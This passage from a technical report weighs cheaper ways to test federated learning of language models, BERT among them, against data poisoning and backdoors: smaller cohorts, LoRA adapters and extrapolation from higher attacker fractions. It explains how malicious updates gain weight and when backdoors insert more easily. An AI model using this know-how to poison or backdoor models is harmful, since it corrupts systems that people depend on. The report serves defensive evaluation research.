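Their experiments had no attackers, and the substitution does not carry over directly to poisoning. In a cohort of 50, a malicious update has a hundred times the weight it would have in a cohort of 5,000. Under norm bounding, malicious updates shift the model by the same amount on average, but in the smaller cohort the shifts are rarer and larger.

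A researcher could correct for this by training 50 honest clients per round and adding malicious updates as often as they would occur in a cohort of 5,000, each with a weight of 1/5,000. This is only a proposal, and it would work only for aggregation rules that average the updates. It would also make honest training too noisy, because random differences between clients affect an average of 50 updates about ten times as much as an average of 5,000.

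Cohort size also affects honest training in other ways. When the cohort grew from 1,000 to 10,000 clients in the FLUTE experiments, the model's accuracy fell from 22.7 to 20.8 per cent with one common training method and barely changed with another (23.1 and 23.0 per cent). In the *Flower* experiments, a model learned more slowly with 1,000 clients per round than with 500. Results from a small cohort may therefore not hold for a large one, even without an attacker.

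### Adapters in place of full training

Training only a small set of added parameters (an adapter), as LoRA does, saves much more memory than computation. If each of 5,000 clients sends 17 million parameters, as in the earlier LoRA set-up for a 6.7-billion-parameter model, the updates take up 340 gigabytes instead of 134 terabytes. But every token still has to pass forward and backward through the whole model. Training skips only the gradient calculation for the frozen parameters, which cuts the operations per parameter from about six to four, so the five-hour run still takes more than three hours.

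Without attackers, training only adapters can work about as well as training the whole model. In the FLUTE experiments, clients fine-tuned BERT, a 109-million-parameter language model, to classify tweets as positive or negative. Accuracy was 83.5 per cent when they trained the whole model and 83.4 per cent when they trained only 900,000 adapter parameters.

This does not show that the two are equally easy to poison. In the malicious-server experiments described earlier, backdoors were harder to insert when the model had fewer trainable parameters, so an adapter test could understate the danger to a fully trained model. If the real system also uses adapters, the adapter test avoids this bias, takes less compute than full training, and is more realistic.

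### Extrapolating from higher fractions

Testing with 1 or 10 per cent of clients compromised and extrapolating in a straight line to 0.01 per cent takes the least compute, but the evidence from attacked runs is mostly against it. In Khan and colleagues' test on Stack Overflow, the attack did serious damage at 20 per cent but none below 2 per cent, so a straight line from the higher figure would have wrongly predicted damage at the lower fractions.

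Under plain averaging, extrapolation can instead underestimate the damage, because a single scaled-up update can ruin the model. Extrapolating linearly from 1 per cent attackers to 0.01 per cent would predict a hundredth of the damage, even though nearly every run in the example would still contain an attack.

Norm bounding offers a better basis for extrapolation, because the attackers' largest total push depends on the number of rounds multiplied by M. A researcher might therefore test an M of 0.1 per cent for 300 rounds instead of 0.01 per cent for 3,000, using a tenth of the compute. But when Shejwalkar and colleagues ran short and long tests of norm bounding that allowed the same total push, they got different losses. A researcher who had run only the short test might have thought the system safer than it was.
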